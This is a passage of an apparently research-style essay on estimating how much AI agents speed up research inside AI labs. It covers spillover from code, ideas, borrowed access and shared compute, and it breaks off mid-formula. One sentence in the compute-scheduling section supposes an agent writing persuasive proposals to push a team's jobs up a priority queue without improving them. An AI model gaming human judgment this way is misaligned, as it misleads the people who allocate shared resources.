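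The eightfold rise in merged code means that shared code may be changing much faster. Anthropic warns that counting lines measures quantity rather than quality, and that 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". An argument from the discussion of a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa of METR shows why code output can rise much more than productivity. If engineers used to spend half their time on code, and each unit of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to test, then instant coding would let them spend all their time on the other work and produce twice as much code. An eightfold increase then means that each unit of other work now comes with at least four times as much code as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the post's assumptions. Anthropic's total also doesn't separate the extra code that is exploratory tooling, which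 may never leave the team that built it, from the extra code that is long-postponed cleanup, which could help everyone.

Anthropic repeats the training-code test with each model it releases. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast. The test comes closest to the loading-code example, because it measures the kind of improvement that one team can merge and every team can use. The lab's real training code has presumably had years of tuning, though, and has much less slack. Training is also only part of the work. If a step takes up a fraction $p$ of a project's time and becomes $k$ times as fast, the whole project becomes

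$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

times as fast. With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 52$, that is 1.11.

Counts of agents and agent workdays measure the amount of AI labor but not where it goes. OpenAI counts eight hours of agent running time as a workday. Its "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its data cover most but not all agent use. Running time is also a loose guide to work done, because Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Thirty thousand agents could be working mostly on code that no other team runs, or a few hundred of them could be rewriting the training program that everyone depends on. OpenAI's breakdown of agent use by task helps a little. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January 2026 and had grown by August, but it combines shared infrastructure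 with code for single experiments.

### Measuring a control team's exposure

A lab can do much better with its own records. The merge history lists every change to the common code, when it went in and who made it. A dependency graph shows which pieces of code rely on which others, so the lab can trace what a control team's experiments use, including indirect dependencies the team has never opened. The lab also logs tool calls, the actions by which an agent opens a file or runs a command. These logs would show, for example, whether a control team's agent read notes written by a treated team's agent.

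From these records the lab can calculate an exposure score for each control team. Let $w_{if}$ be the share of team $i$'s running time that it spends in file $f$, and $c_f$ the share of that file's lines that treated teams' agents have written since March. Then

$$E_i = \sum_f w_{if}\, c_f.$$

Suppose a control team's experiments spend half their time in the shared training loop, 30% in the shared loading code and the rest in the team's own files. By June, treated teams' agents have written 20% of the training loop and 70% of the loading code. The team's exposure is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.31$.

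The lab should take the weights $w_{if}$ from February, because teams may later move toward code that the agent improved or away from code that it broke. It also needs to know which version of the code each experiment ran, since a team that stays on an old version doesn't receive a change on the day of the merge. The tags have to record the team and the model, because an "AI-written" tag alone is of little use when AI writes nine-tenths of the code. The same records could help a lab decide which teams to group in an experiment.

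The score would be 0.31 whether the agents had doubled the speed of the loading code, renamed its variables or introduced a bug, so it does not measure the effect of their changes. The number of lines changed does not measure it either, since a one-line change can matter more than ten thousand lines of tests.

Control teams that are more exposed to spillover may produce more for other reasons. Teams that rely heavily on shared training code are probably the ones doing large training runs, and they might have sped up anyway when new chips arrived. A lab that chose its treated teams by lottery could get around this much as Miguel and Kremer did in Kenya. It would compare control teams that depend equally on other teams' code but differ, by chance, in how many of the teams supplying that code were treated. With ten control teams, the estimate would be very imprecise, and if they all run the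 same training loop, their exposure may barely differ.

The lab can directly measure part of the effect of a single change by running the same experiment on the old code and the new code. This would show that the new loading code saves two hours per run, but not how a control team uses that time. A team that was waiting for someone to interpret last week's results may not use it at all.

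## Ideas, habits and borrowed access

Even if the lab gave every team a private copy of the code, control teams would still gain from the agent, because researchers talk to each other. A control team might hear about a result the agent produced, copy the way a colleague on a treated team works with AI, or ask that colleague to run a task. These three routes affect the measured gap between treated and control teams differently, and the usual statistical corrections deal with only the last.

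### Ideas

Suppose a treated team leaves the agent running over a weekend to try 200 schedules for the learning rate, the setting that controls how much a model changes at each step of training. One schedule reaches the usual result in 15% fewer steps. A researcher mentions this at Thursday's meeting, and by Friday a control team has copied the schedule into its own settings file. The control team benefits from the whole search without using the agent, even if nobody merges the schedule into shared code.

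Control teams can also learn from a treated team's failures. If the treated team shows that a promising method doesn't work, a control team can run ten useful experiments instead of ten on that method. As with cleaner training data, the gain wouldn't show up in a count of experiments.

Good ideas raise control teams' output, which narrows the gap. But treated teams hear the same talks, and they may gain more from them because they can test a new idea overnight. In the earlier model with $m = 100$, $t = 20$ and half the lab treated, if spillover is worth $a = 30$ to treated teams and $b = 15$ to control teams, the gap is 27.5. This is more than the 20 a team would gain from having the agent alone, but far less than the total effect of 50.

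Ideas from treated teams can also harm control teams. A team with an agent produces more findings, and some will be wrong, so a control team could lose two weeks to a false lead. Or a treated team might be first to solve a problem both teams were working on, and the control team might drop its half-finished project. The control team's output then falls and the gap between the two widens, although the lab has lost only some duplicate work.

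How far ideas travel probably depends a lot on whether people have an occasion to share them. Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, ran an experiment with 653 sales agents at a call centre. For four weeks, some agents met a randomly chosen partner and filled in a worksheet about their difficult calls and the partner's advice. Their revenue per call rose by 24%, and most of the gain was still there 20 weeks after the meetings ended. Other pairs got a bonus for raising their joint revenue but no meetings. They gained 13%, which disappeared once the bonuses stopped. (The journal version, Saouma, Stanton and colleagues (2020), also titled *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, puts the average gain from the meetings at over 15%.)

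Weak sellers who met strong ones gained the most. Paying the strong sellers to help had no lasting effect, so the main obstacle seems to have been reluctance to ask for help. One agent described an "intimidation factor" that the meetings had removed.

The experiment had two control groups. One worked in the same two offices as the treated agents, and the other was 600 miles away and didn't know about the experiment. The gain from the meetings was about 24% against either group. If sales techniques had spread quickly to the nearby control agents, the gain measured against them would have been smaller than the gain measured against the distant office. So the knowledge seems to have stayed mostly with the people in the meetings.

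I would not expect AI researchers to be so insulated from one another.

Sales agents work alone and are paid partly on how they compare with colleagues, whereas researchers present results to each other as part of their job. A lab that holds weekly sessions on what people have learned from the new AI agent adds spillover to its own rollout, because those sessions are close to the structured meetings.

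### Habits

A habit affects every later task, while an idea usually helps with only one project. After a month with the agent, a treated researcher might have learned to split a job into ten pieces, run them in parallel and have a second copy of the model check the results. A control researcher at the next desk can copy this method using February's model.

Suppose a control team using the old model finishes 10 experiments a week with its old habits and 12 with the new habits. A treated team, with the new agent and the new habits, finishes 14. The gap between the teams is 4 before the habits spread to the control team and 2 afterwards. The agent's effect is 2 if people would have worked out the new habits by June anyway, and 4 if they learned them only because the agent made them worth learning.

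Skill with AI tools can matter a great deal. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a complete novice to get little from generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. However, habits learned on a newer model do not always work on an older one. If a control researcher with an older model copies a colleague's practice of leaving the agent alone for eight hours, the computing time may be wasted.

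The closest direct evidence comes from a large company that introduced the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in phases during 2024. In *Seniority, Spillovers, and AI-Enhanced Code Contributions*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) linked daily Copilot use to code contributions and seniority records for 743 active developers from January 2024 to March 2025. Developers who adopted Copilot contributed more code, particularly when they used it actively, and senior developers gained more than junior ones. Junior developers' contributions also rose more if their senior teammates were active users, which Ye and colleagues interpret as spillover.

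That pattern fits the spread of habits, but it could also come from the way companies form teams. A phased rollout sets when people get access, but not which seniors use the tool heavily or which juniors work with them. An energetic senior developer may attract promising juniors, or a busy project may raise both everyone's contributions and their use of Copilot. To separate these explanations, the company would have to randomize the seniors' access and compare juniors on otherwise similar teams.

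Even if spillover explains the whole difference, it need not narrow the gap between treated and control teams as leaks to a control group do. When a lab gives the agent to whole teams, a junior who learns from a senior teammate is also in the treated group, so the gain counts towards that group's output. Only habits that spread to control teams raise the control teams' output.

Colleagues also seem to influence whether people use a tool at all. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. Their analysis of the agent Copilot CLI compared engineers in the same week and the same broad division, adjusting for seniority and past activity.

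| Colleagues who had used the agent in the past two weeks | Increase in the odds of trying it |
|---|---|
| Over a quarter of those under the same manager's manager | 216% |
| The engineer's own manager | 82% |
| At least a quarter of regular code-review partners | 54% |

These figures refer to odds rather than probabilities. If an engineer without such colleagues had a 5% chance of trying the agent in a given week, a 216% increase in the odds would raise the chance to about 14%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues say they can't separate peer influence from the tendency of similar engineers to work near each other.

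If some of this is influence, the effect of giving a team access depends on how many other teams already have it. The first wave might use the agent less than later waves simply because nobody nearby is using it. Control staff would also want the agent more as more people around them used it.

The same study estimated that adopters of Copilot CLI or Claude Code merged 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have. To predict what adopters would have done without the tools, it used the output of engineers who never adopted either tool. But one engineer described using agents to create tools "for our team and others to use". If those tools also helped non-adopters, the 24% estimate would leave out that gain.

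### Borrowed access

A researcher on a control team might ask a friend on a treated team to give the agent a stubborn bug, and have a fix within the hour. The control team has then used the agent, although the rollout schedule says it does not have access. Statisticians call this noncompliance, meaning that participants do not keep to their assigned treatment.

Borrowed access is also spillover, because the friend's access to the agent changed another team's output. The friend loses some time on the favour too, which slightly lowers the treated team's output. By contrast, a control researcher who hears about a result in a talk is still complying with the schedule. One who gets a login by mistake is not complying, but needs no help from a treated team.

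The simplest response to borrowed access is an intention-to-treat estimate, which compares teams according to the schedule and ignores what they used. If the lab randomized the schedule, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of being scheduled for access rather than the effect of using the agent. If control teams borrowed the agent as much as treated teams used it, the estimate could be close to zero even if the agent was very useful.

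An instrumental-variable correction tries to recover the effect of using the agent. It divides the difference in output by the difference in use:

$$\frac{\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0}{\bar{D}_1 - \bar{D}_0}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is average output, $\bar{D}$ is the average share of work done with the agent, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for treated and control teams. Suppose a team finishes 100 experiments a month without the agent and 120 if it uses the agent for everything.

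| | Treated teams | Control teams | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with the agent | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Output with borrowing only | 116 | 104 | 12 |
| Output with borrowing, ideas and habits | 120 | 114 | 6 |

With borrowing only, the intention-to-treat estimate is 12, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 20, the true own effect. In the last row, ideas and habits add 4 experiments to each treated team and 10 to each control team. The intention-to-treat estimate falls to 6 and the corrected estimate to 10, half the true own effect. The correction increases the error from spillover from 6 experiments to 10, because it divides that error by 0.6 too.

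The method assumes that the lottery affects a team's output only through that team's own use of the agent, and ideas and habits violate this assumption. If ideas and habits had helped both groups equally, the corrected estimate would still be 20, but that is the effect of a team's own use of the agent, not the total effect.

The correction also requires accurate records of use. Control teams' borrowed tasks run on treated colleagues' accounts, so the lab's logs could show treated teams using the agent for the equivalent of 100% of their work and control teams using it for none. The lab would then divide 12 by 1, which would leave the estimate unchanged.

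People on control teams probably borrow the agent for the tasks where it helps most. Both groups then do those tasks with the agent, so comparing the groups doesn't show how much it helps with them. The corrected estimate covers only the work for which the lottery changed whether a team used the agent, and it may understate the agent's benefit for other work.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports noncompliance in three company trials of an early version of Copilot. At Microsoft, about half of 1,746 developers got access in September 2022, but only 8.5% of them signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails the following February raised the share to 42.5%. Only 0.5% of the control group got early access, because they worked on related products. Microsoft ended the trial early, in April 2023, because control developers had heard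 about AI coding tools and were asking for them.

Across the Microsoft trial and one at Accenture, assignment to the treated group raised completed code changes by 4.7% (standard error 3.6). The instrumental-variable estimate for developers who adopted Copilot was 20.2%, but its standard error was 14.4, because dividing the effect of assignment by a small difference in use between the groups magnifies the noise along with the effect. The paper's preferred estimate of 26.1% (standard error 10.3) adds a third company and gives more weight to periods when use differed most between the groups.

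That third company gave 3,054 developers access in stages, with each team's start date chosen at random. All of them had access within six weeks, which was too short a comparison for a precise estimate, even with thousands of developers. The estimate from this company alone was 54%, with a standard error of 43.

In these trials, most noncompliance came from treated developers who did not use the tool. In an AI lab in 2026, it would more likely come from control researchers who borrowed access from treated colleagues. Both kinds shrink the difference in tool use between the groups, but borrowing also takes up the treated colleague's time and puts the control researcher's use in the colleague's logs.

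### Limiting and recording contamination

Paskov and colleagues use "spillover" for the indirect spread of AI's effects through shared strategies or collaboration, and "contamination" for control participants using the restricted tool. Borrowed access could be classed as either. One of their sixteen interviewees said, "I expect cheating to be much more salient in LLM uplift studies" than in drug trials, where patients in the control group usually cannot get the drug.

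The interviewees suggested several remedies:

- monitoring the control group's use of AI
- separating the groups by place or schedule
- issuing restricted laptops or blocking sites
- rewarding people for complying
- offering an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to violations without penalty

A lab can easily block control staff from logging in to its own model, but it is harder to stop them from asking a friend with access to use it for them. The lab could require every agent task to name the project it is for, so that the logs record borrowed work under the right team. Researchers at a lab have deadlines and promotions to think about, and Paskov and colleagues note that strong incentives to perform can encourage a control group to cheat.

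Some interviewees proposed dropping the data of people who broke the rules. In a rollout, this could introduce a new bias, because the control teams that borrow the agent are probably those with the most urgent work or the most use for it. Without them, the remaining control teams would no longer resemble the treated ones. An amnesty for teams that admit borrowing is more useful for estimating how much each team borrowed than for deciding which teams to drop.

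Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, recommend making the intention-to-treat estimate, which keeps everyone in the analysis, the primary result. As a check, they advise reporting the effect on compliers, the people whose use follows their assignment. They also recommend tracking partial compliance through activity logs and offering the control group access after the study, which a staggered rollout does anyway. Nobody has yet tested whether following the paper's 33 guidelines improves studies.

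The choice of primary result matters more than usual when the result informs a decision about a safety threshold. In a drug trial, an estimate that noncompliance pulls towards zero is cautious, because it makes the drug look less beneficial. In a lab deciding whether AI has sped up its research enough to require stronger precautions, the same error makes the speedup look smaller and can falsely reassure the lab. A lab that follows the guidelines should therefore report how much control teams used borrowed access alongside the estimate.

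### Teams that know they are waiting

Control teams may also change how they work because they know that other teams have the agent. Kelly and colleagues warn of "compensatory rivalry", in which the control group works harder to keep up, and "resentful demoralization", in which it loses motivation and does less. Rivalry narrows the gap between treated and control teams, and demoralization widens it. Neither belongs in the total effect, which compares every team having the agent with no team having it, because in neither case is a team waiting while others have the agent.

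Treated teams may also react, for example by working harder out of excitement about a new tool. Participants will know whether they are using an AI agent, but Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can hide this from whoever judges the results. At Microsoft, the gain in merged code did not clearly fade as the novelty wore off. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated it at 29% in February 2026 and 20% in March and April, a difference well within the margin of error.

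In the Microsoft trial that Cui and colleagues studied, control developers were not told about the experiment. An AI lab could hardly keep such an experiment secret from its staff, because they build the model and will know who has it. It can still look for signs that control teams are reacting. Kelly and colleagues recommend logging active working time, which would show whether those teams had started working longer hours or had slackened off.

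Postponed work may be the largest of these problems. A control team that expects the agent in July has good reason to postpone its most tedious coding until then, much as METR's programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. In the earlier difference-in-differences example, waiting teams ran 10 experiments a week in June and the estimated effect was 3. If each waiting team had postponed 2 experiments a week, it would have run only 8 a week in June, and the estimate would have risen to 5.

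In July the waiting teams would work through their backlog with the agent, and their output would rise by more than the agent alone would cause. A lab that compared their output before and after July would overstate the effect a second time. It could reduce the problem by announcing each team's date only a week or two ahead, and detect it by checking whether control teams' backlogs grew during the spring.

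## Shared compute queues and scarce reviewers

A chip that is running one team's experiment isn't free to run another's, so if treated teams use the new agent to launch more experiments, control teams may wait longer for their own results. They may also wait longer for the chips that run the agents and for people to review their code. This competition usually hurts control teams, so it tends to make the measured gap between treated and control teams larger than the total effect.

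### How a lab rations its chips

AI labs train and run models on accelerators, which are specialized chips such as GPUs. Most of their spending on compute (computing power) goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he says that compute has been scarce at OpenAI for years, and that some people's output on every team depends on their share of it. Dividing it causes the company's "most intense internal conversations".

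In *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, the research institute Ai2 describes how it rations GPUs. About 150 researchers share thousands of GPUs, and at any moment they request two to three times as many as there are. Ai2 used to let researchers set their jobs' priority, but eventually every job on the cluster had high priority. Some people ran empty jobs to keep a GPU ready for debugging. Ai2 also tried giving important projects their own GPUs, but these sat idle whenever a project had nothing to run. It now gives each project a budget of GPU time, and the scheduler uses the budgets to decide which waiting job runs next.

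Compute allocations can also change during a comparison. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google cut compute for one of researcher Noam Shazeer's teams in favour of another project. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. At that frequency, a rollout from March to July would probably include at least one review. If managers gave more chips to the teams with the best recent results, treated teams might gain chips from control teams because the agent had improved their results. The gap between treated and control teams would then include the effect of the extra chips.

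### Thirty percent more jobs

In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, jobs arrive at random and one machine handles them in turn. The average time from submitting a job to getting the result is

$$\frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrivals}}.$$

Suppose a cluster can finish 100 jobs a day and a lab's twenty teams submit 80 in total. The average time from submission to completion is 1/20 of a day, or 1.2 hours. Ten teams then get the agent and submit 30% more jobs, which raises their total from 40 to 52 and the lab's total from 80 to 92. The average time rises to 1/8 of a day, or 3 hours, for both treated and control teams.

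| Teams with the agent | Jobs submitted per day | Average time | Jobs finished per treated team | Jobs finished per control team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | 1.2 hours | none treated | 4 |
| ten | 92 | 3 hours | 5.2 | 4 |
| twenty | 104 | grows without limit | at most 5 | none left |

During the trial, the ten treated teams finish 30% more jobs than the ten control teams, and the cluster has room for the extra jobs. If all twenty teams get the agent, the cluster fills up, so the total number of finished jobs can rise by at most 25%, from 80 to 100.

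The error is much larger in a lab that starts closer to capacity. If the teams had submitted 95 jobs a day and only two teams had received the agent, the cluster could still have finished every job. The treated teams would again be 30% ahead, but a full rollout could add only about 5%.

Counting finished jobs also hides the harm to control teams. They finish 4 jobs a day with or without the rollout, but each result arrives 1.8 hours later. That matters to a researcher who needs one result before designing the next experiment. If planning takes two hours, each round of planning and waiting goes from 3.2 hours to 5, and the researcher gets through 36% fewer rounds. (Researchers who work this way would also submit fewer jobs, which would shorten the queue again, so the true loss would be smaller.)

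### Three rules for a full cluster

When teams ask for more than the cluster can run, as at Ai2, the spillover depends on how the lab chooses between jobs. In this example, each of twenty teams requests 10 jobs a day, 4 promising and 6 routine. The cluster can run 100 of these 200, and the lab drops the rest at the end of the day. A team with the agent requests 13 jobs, 6 promising and 7 routine.

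The table shows how many jobs each team runs per day, with the number of promising ones in brackets.

| Rule | Nobody has the agent | Treated team, half the lab treated | Control team, half the lab treated | Everybody has the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 (2) | 5.7 (2.6) | 4.3 (1.7) | 5 (2.3) |
| Equal fixed quotas | 5 (4) | 5 (5) | 5 (4) | 5 (5) |
| Promising jobs first | 5 (4) | 6 (6) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) |

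Under first come, first served, every request has the same chance of running. Treated teams request 30% more jobs than control teams and so run 30% more, but they take the extra slots from control teams. Once every team has the agent, each is back to 5 jobs a day, so the total effect on the number of jobs is zero. The agent does improve the mix of jobs, so the total effect on promising jobs is 15%, but the gap between treated and control teams is 50%.

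With fixed quotas, each team runs its best 5 jobs and no team can take another's slots, so there is no spillover. The gap in promising jobs is 25%, the same as the total effect. Because every team runs 5 jobs, a lab that only counted jobs would conclude that the agent had no effect.

If the lab runs promising jobs first, each control team loses one job a day, but only a routine one. The gap in promising jobs between treated and control teams is still 50%, twice the total effect. Treated teams can run all 6 of their promising jobs only because control teams have fewer. Someone also has to judge which jobs are promising. At Ai2, researchers' own priority labels became useless for this, and an agent that writes persuasive proposals could move a treated team's jobs up the queue without making them any better.

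With fixed quotas, the gap between treated and control teams measures how much more a team can do with the same chips. If the agent mainly helps by letting people run many more experiments, a quota stops them from doing so, and the lab won't see what it could gain by buying more chips. Quotas also protect control teams only if no team can exceed its quota. Ai2's old scheduler let teams exceed their limits by using idle GPUs. Under a rule like that, control teams may have been relying on chips that the treated teams left idle, and would lose them once the agent gave the treated teams more to run.

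The total effect itself depends on whether the lab adds compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}.$$

If AI doubles a lab's effective labor, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast with compute held constant, and twice as fast if the lab also doubles its experiment compute. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add compute, and so credits AI with less than half of the company's recent acceleration, where METR credited it with 80%. The 1.46 figure applies to a trial with fixed compute quotas. A lab that plans to buy chips as its researchers speed up will see a speedup closer to 2 times, and should decide in advance whether to count the difference as an effect of AI.

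### What internet companies found

Internet companies have studied this problem for years, because their users also compete for limited capacity. In *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) had ten applications send data over one link, each using one or two connections. Applications with two connections were twice as fast as those with one, however many of the ten used two. But when all ten used two, none was faster than when all used one, and the share of data that had to be resent tripled. The link had a fixed capacity and divided it equally among connections, just as a full first-come-first-served cluster divides its slots among requests.

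Budgets can cause the same error. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020) gives the example of an advertiser that has $100 and pays $20 each time its ad appears. LinkedIn improves how it matches ads to members. If it tries the new method on half of its members, more of the $100 goes to showing ads to that half, and the method seems to raise revenue. But if the advertiser was already spending the whole $100, using the method for everyone would not raise revenue. Liu and colleagues report that experiments that ignore this kind of interference typically overestimate an effect by one to two times.

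Their solution is to divide the members at random into two halves and split every advertiser's budget the same way, so that spending on one half can't use up the other's budget. This works if each half behaves like a smaller copy of the whole market, which is plausible with millions of members. A lab could similarly reserve part of its compute for a trial, but half a cluster won't behave like a smaller copy of the whole if the most important training runs need all of it. Splitting also limits how many tests a company can run at once, since each further test divides the budgets again. *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2024) proposes running tests in parallel in separate parts of the market. Across 99 experiments, the results were close to those from split budgets, but some bias remained.

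*Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) instead corrects the estimate using records of the queue. In its model, customers see a price and the length of the queue before deciding whether to join. A lower price makes more of them join at any given length, which is the direct effect. It also makes the queue longer, which can put off later customers. Randomly offering customers slightly different prices measures only the direct effect. But in this model, one can calculate the total effect from the direct effect at each queue length and how often the queue is that long.

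For a lab, the formula would be

$$\text{change in jobs per day} = \mu\, \pi_0 \sum_{k} \Delta_k \, P(\text{more than } k \text{ jobs in the system}),$$

where $\mu$ is capacity, $\pi_0$ is the fraction of time the system is empty, and $\Delta_k$ is the percentage by which treated teams submit more than control teams when $k$ jobs are in the system.

The simplest case is a machine with no waiting line, where a job runs if the machine is free and is dropped otherwise. If the machine can finish 100 jobs a day and teams try to submit 100, it is busy half the time and finishes 50. If the agent makes teams try 2% more often, treated teams run 2% more jobs than control teams. For a full rollout, the formula gives $100 \times 0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ extra jobs a day, a 1% increase. Half of the direct gain disappears because the machine is busy more often.

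The method is attractive because a lab already logs its queue. However, it assumes a single queue where jobs run in order of arrival and take the same average time in both groups. It also estimates the effect of small changes, and a 30% rise in submissions caused by an agent would not be small.

### Chips for running the agent

Running the agent also takes chips. If the lab can run 1,000 copies at once and each treated team wants 80, ten treated teams use 800 and nobody waits. Twenty teams would want 1,600, so each would get only 50. The comparison in June would measure the benefit of 80 copies per team, which the lab could not provide to every team.

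Medical researchers have met this problem in trials where patients share a limited staff. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, discuss a program for tuberculosis patients in Kenya, in which staff contact patients who fail to confirm that they have taken their medicine. If the number of staff is fixed, enrolling more patients eventually makes each wait longer for help, which shrinks the measured benefit. Past a certain point, a larger trial is less likely to detect the benefit than a smaller one. Boutilier and colleagues recommend that every such trial report how quickly participants got the service. A lab could likewise report how many copies of the agent each team ran and how long the team's requests waited.

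Running agents may also take chips away from experiments. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a video in which Brockman said that demand for OpenAI's products was making it hard to invest in research. Agents used inside a lab could have the same effect. If the lab moved a tenth of its experiment chips to running the agent, control teams would have fewer chips for their experiments and get none of the agent's direct benefit.

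### People who review the work

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for three types of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone.

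| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and manage the releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two had equal weight at some stage, doubling the code with human effort unchanged would raise that stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

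Slow reviews don't have to cause spillover. If each team reviews its own code, they reduce that team's gain from the agent, and the comparison correctly includes the loss. But changes to a lab's shared code may need approval from a few people who know it well. Suppose these reviewers can handle 100 changes a day and receive 80. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alongside developers raised pull requests by 65%. With that increase in half the lab's teams, reviewers would receive 106 changes a day, and control teams' changes would wait in the same growing backlog. Reviewers could keep up by reading less carefully, but then more defects would get into the shared code.

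The study covers public code, not companies' internal software, and it could measure quality only indirectly. Much of a lab's experimental code may also need no formal review. Chan and colleagues expect automated research to produce more experiments, code and decisions for people to check, but they also think AI could do some of the checking and free people from routine work. If treated researchers spent some of the time they saved reviewing other teams' changes, control teams would wait less than before.

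### When treated teams use less

The agent might also reduce demand for compute by catching bugs before a run starts, testing ideas on smaller models, or predicting that an experiment isn't worth running. Suppose that in the first queue example, treated teams skip a quarter of their jobs and learn just as much from the rest. Arrivals fall from 80 to 70 a day, and everyone's average time falls from 1.2 hours to 0.8. If every team had the agent, it would fall to 0.6 hours. A comparison of the two groups would show no difference in waiting time, and treated teams would seem less productive because they finish 25% fewer jobs.

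Something like this happened at Netflix, which limited the data rate of its videos during the pandemic to relieve congested networks. Spang and colleagues tested the limit on two very similar links, applying it to 95% of the traffic on one and 5% on the other. Within each link, limited traffic moved about 5% more slowly than the rest, so either test alone would have suggested that the limit slowed traffic slightly. But limited traffic on the first link was 12% faster than unlimited traffic on the second. The few unlimited videos on the first link were also 16% faster than those on the second, because the limited videos left more capacity free.

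At a lab like Ai2, where other jobs are always waiting, the freed chips might not shorten the queue, but they would let more of those jobs run. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of compute pushes labs to use it more efficiently, so the most congested labs may have the most reason to use agents this way.

The little evidence from inside a frontier lab suggests that demand for compute has risen. Tadepalli quotes Anthropic researchers who told METR that they now try many more experiments at once. One said that people can "spam 10 ideas", and another was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". However, Tadepalli notes that METR expected no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months, and thinks this is because Anthropic can add more. Outsiders can't easily check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

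A lab can check for this spillover in its own scheduler's logs, which show which team submitted each job, how many chips it used and how long it waited. The lab could compare treated teams' chip use before and after they got the agent. It could also replay the spring's jobs in a simulation with the treated teams' demand set back to February's level, and see how much sooner control teams would have had their results. The simulation would not show which other experiments the control teams would have run if they had waited less.

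## Randomizing clusters of teams

The Kenyan deworming program treated whole schools, which kept much of the spillover inside the treated group. An AI lab can similarly group teams that strongly affect one another into clusters, then randomly choose which clusters get the agent. A treated cluster should then work somewhat like a lab where everybody has the agent, and a control cluster like a lab where nobody does. If so, the difference between treated and control clusters will be closer to the total effect than the difference between treated and control teams randomized individually.

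### Drawing the map

The lab starts by mapping which teams affect which. Each team is a point, and the link between two teams is weighted by how much they share. For code, the lab can take the weights from the dependency records it uses to calculate exposure scores. Calendars and review histories show who meets whom, and the scheduler's logs show which teams compete for the same chips. As with the exposure score, these records should come from before the rollout.

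Combining the weights takes some judgement, since there is no set number of shared meetings that counts as much as one shared data loader. A lab could try several weightings and check whether they produce roughly the same clusters.

Next it cuts the map where the links are fewest. Suppose teams A, B and C all work with one another, as do D, E and F, and the only other link is between C and D.

| Clusters | Links inside clusters | Links cut |
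|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D, E, F | 6 | 1 |
| A, B, D and C, E, F | 2 | 5 |

A lab with hundreds of teams or thousands of people needs software to divide them into clusters. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes how Meta runs community-detection algorithms on its social network to form clusters, then randomizes the clusters. Once the lab has its clusters, a lottery assigns each one a start date that all its teams share.

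### What gets through the cuts

The design works perfectly if no spillover crosses a cut, because each team in a treated cluster then produces what it would produce if the whole lab had the agent. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls this condition partial interference, meaning that people can affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. Hudgens and Halloran's definitions of vaccine effects rest on it. *Cluster Randomized Designs for One-Sided Bipartite Experiments* (2022) shows that the bias can be zero even when links are cut, as long as every cut link has zero weight.

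Partial interference may be a reasonable assumption for villages a day's walk apart, but online social networks rarely divide into such separate groups. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013) developed a method for these networks in *Graph Cluster Randomization*. They call a person "network exposed" to a treatment if the person responds as though everyone had it. The experimenter has to choose a rule for when someone counts as network exposed. A strict rule is that the person and all of the person's contacts have the treatment.

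Under the strict rule, a lottery among single teams almost never produces an exposed team. If a team has links to nine others and a coin toss decides each team's access, all ten get the agent with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. If a coin toss instead decides access for each cluster and the ten teams lie in only two clusters, the probability is one in four. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) points out that this probability still falls exponentially, but with the number of clusters a unit touches rather than its number of links. An infrastructure team with links to eight clusters would be exposed with probability 1/256.

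Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014), in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, ask how much bias remains when influence does cross the cuts. Let $B_{ij}$ be the change in team $i$'s output when team $j$ gets the agent, so that $B_{ii}$ is the own effect. If these changes simply add up, the total effect in a lab of $N$ teams is

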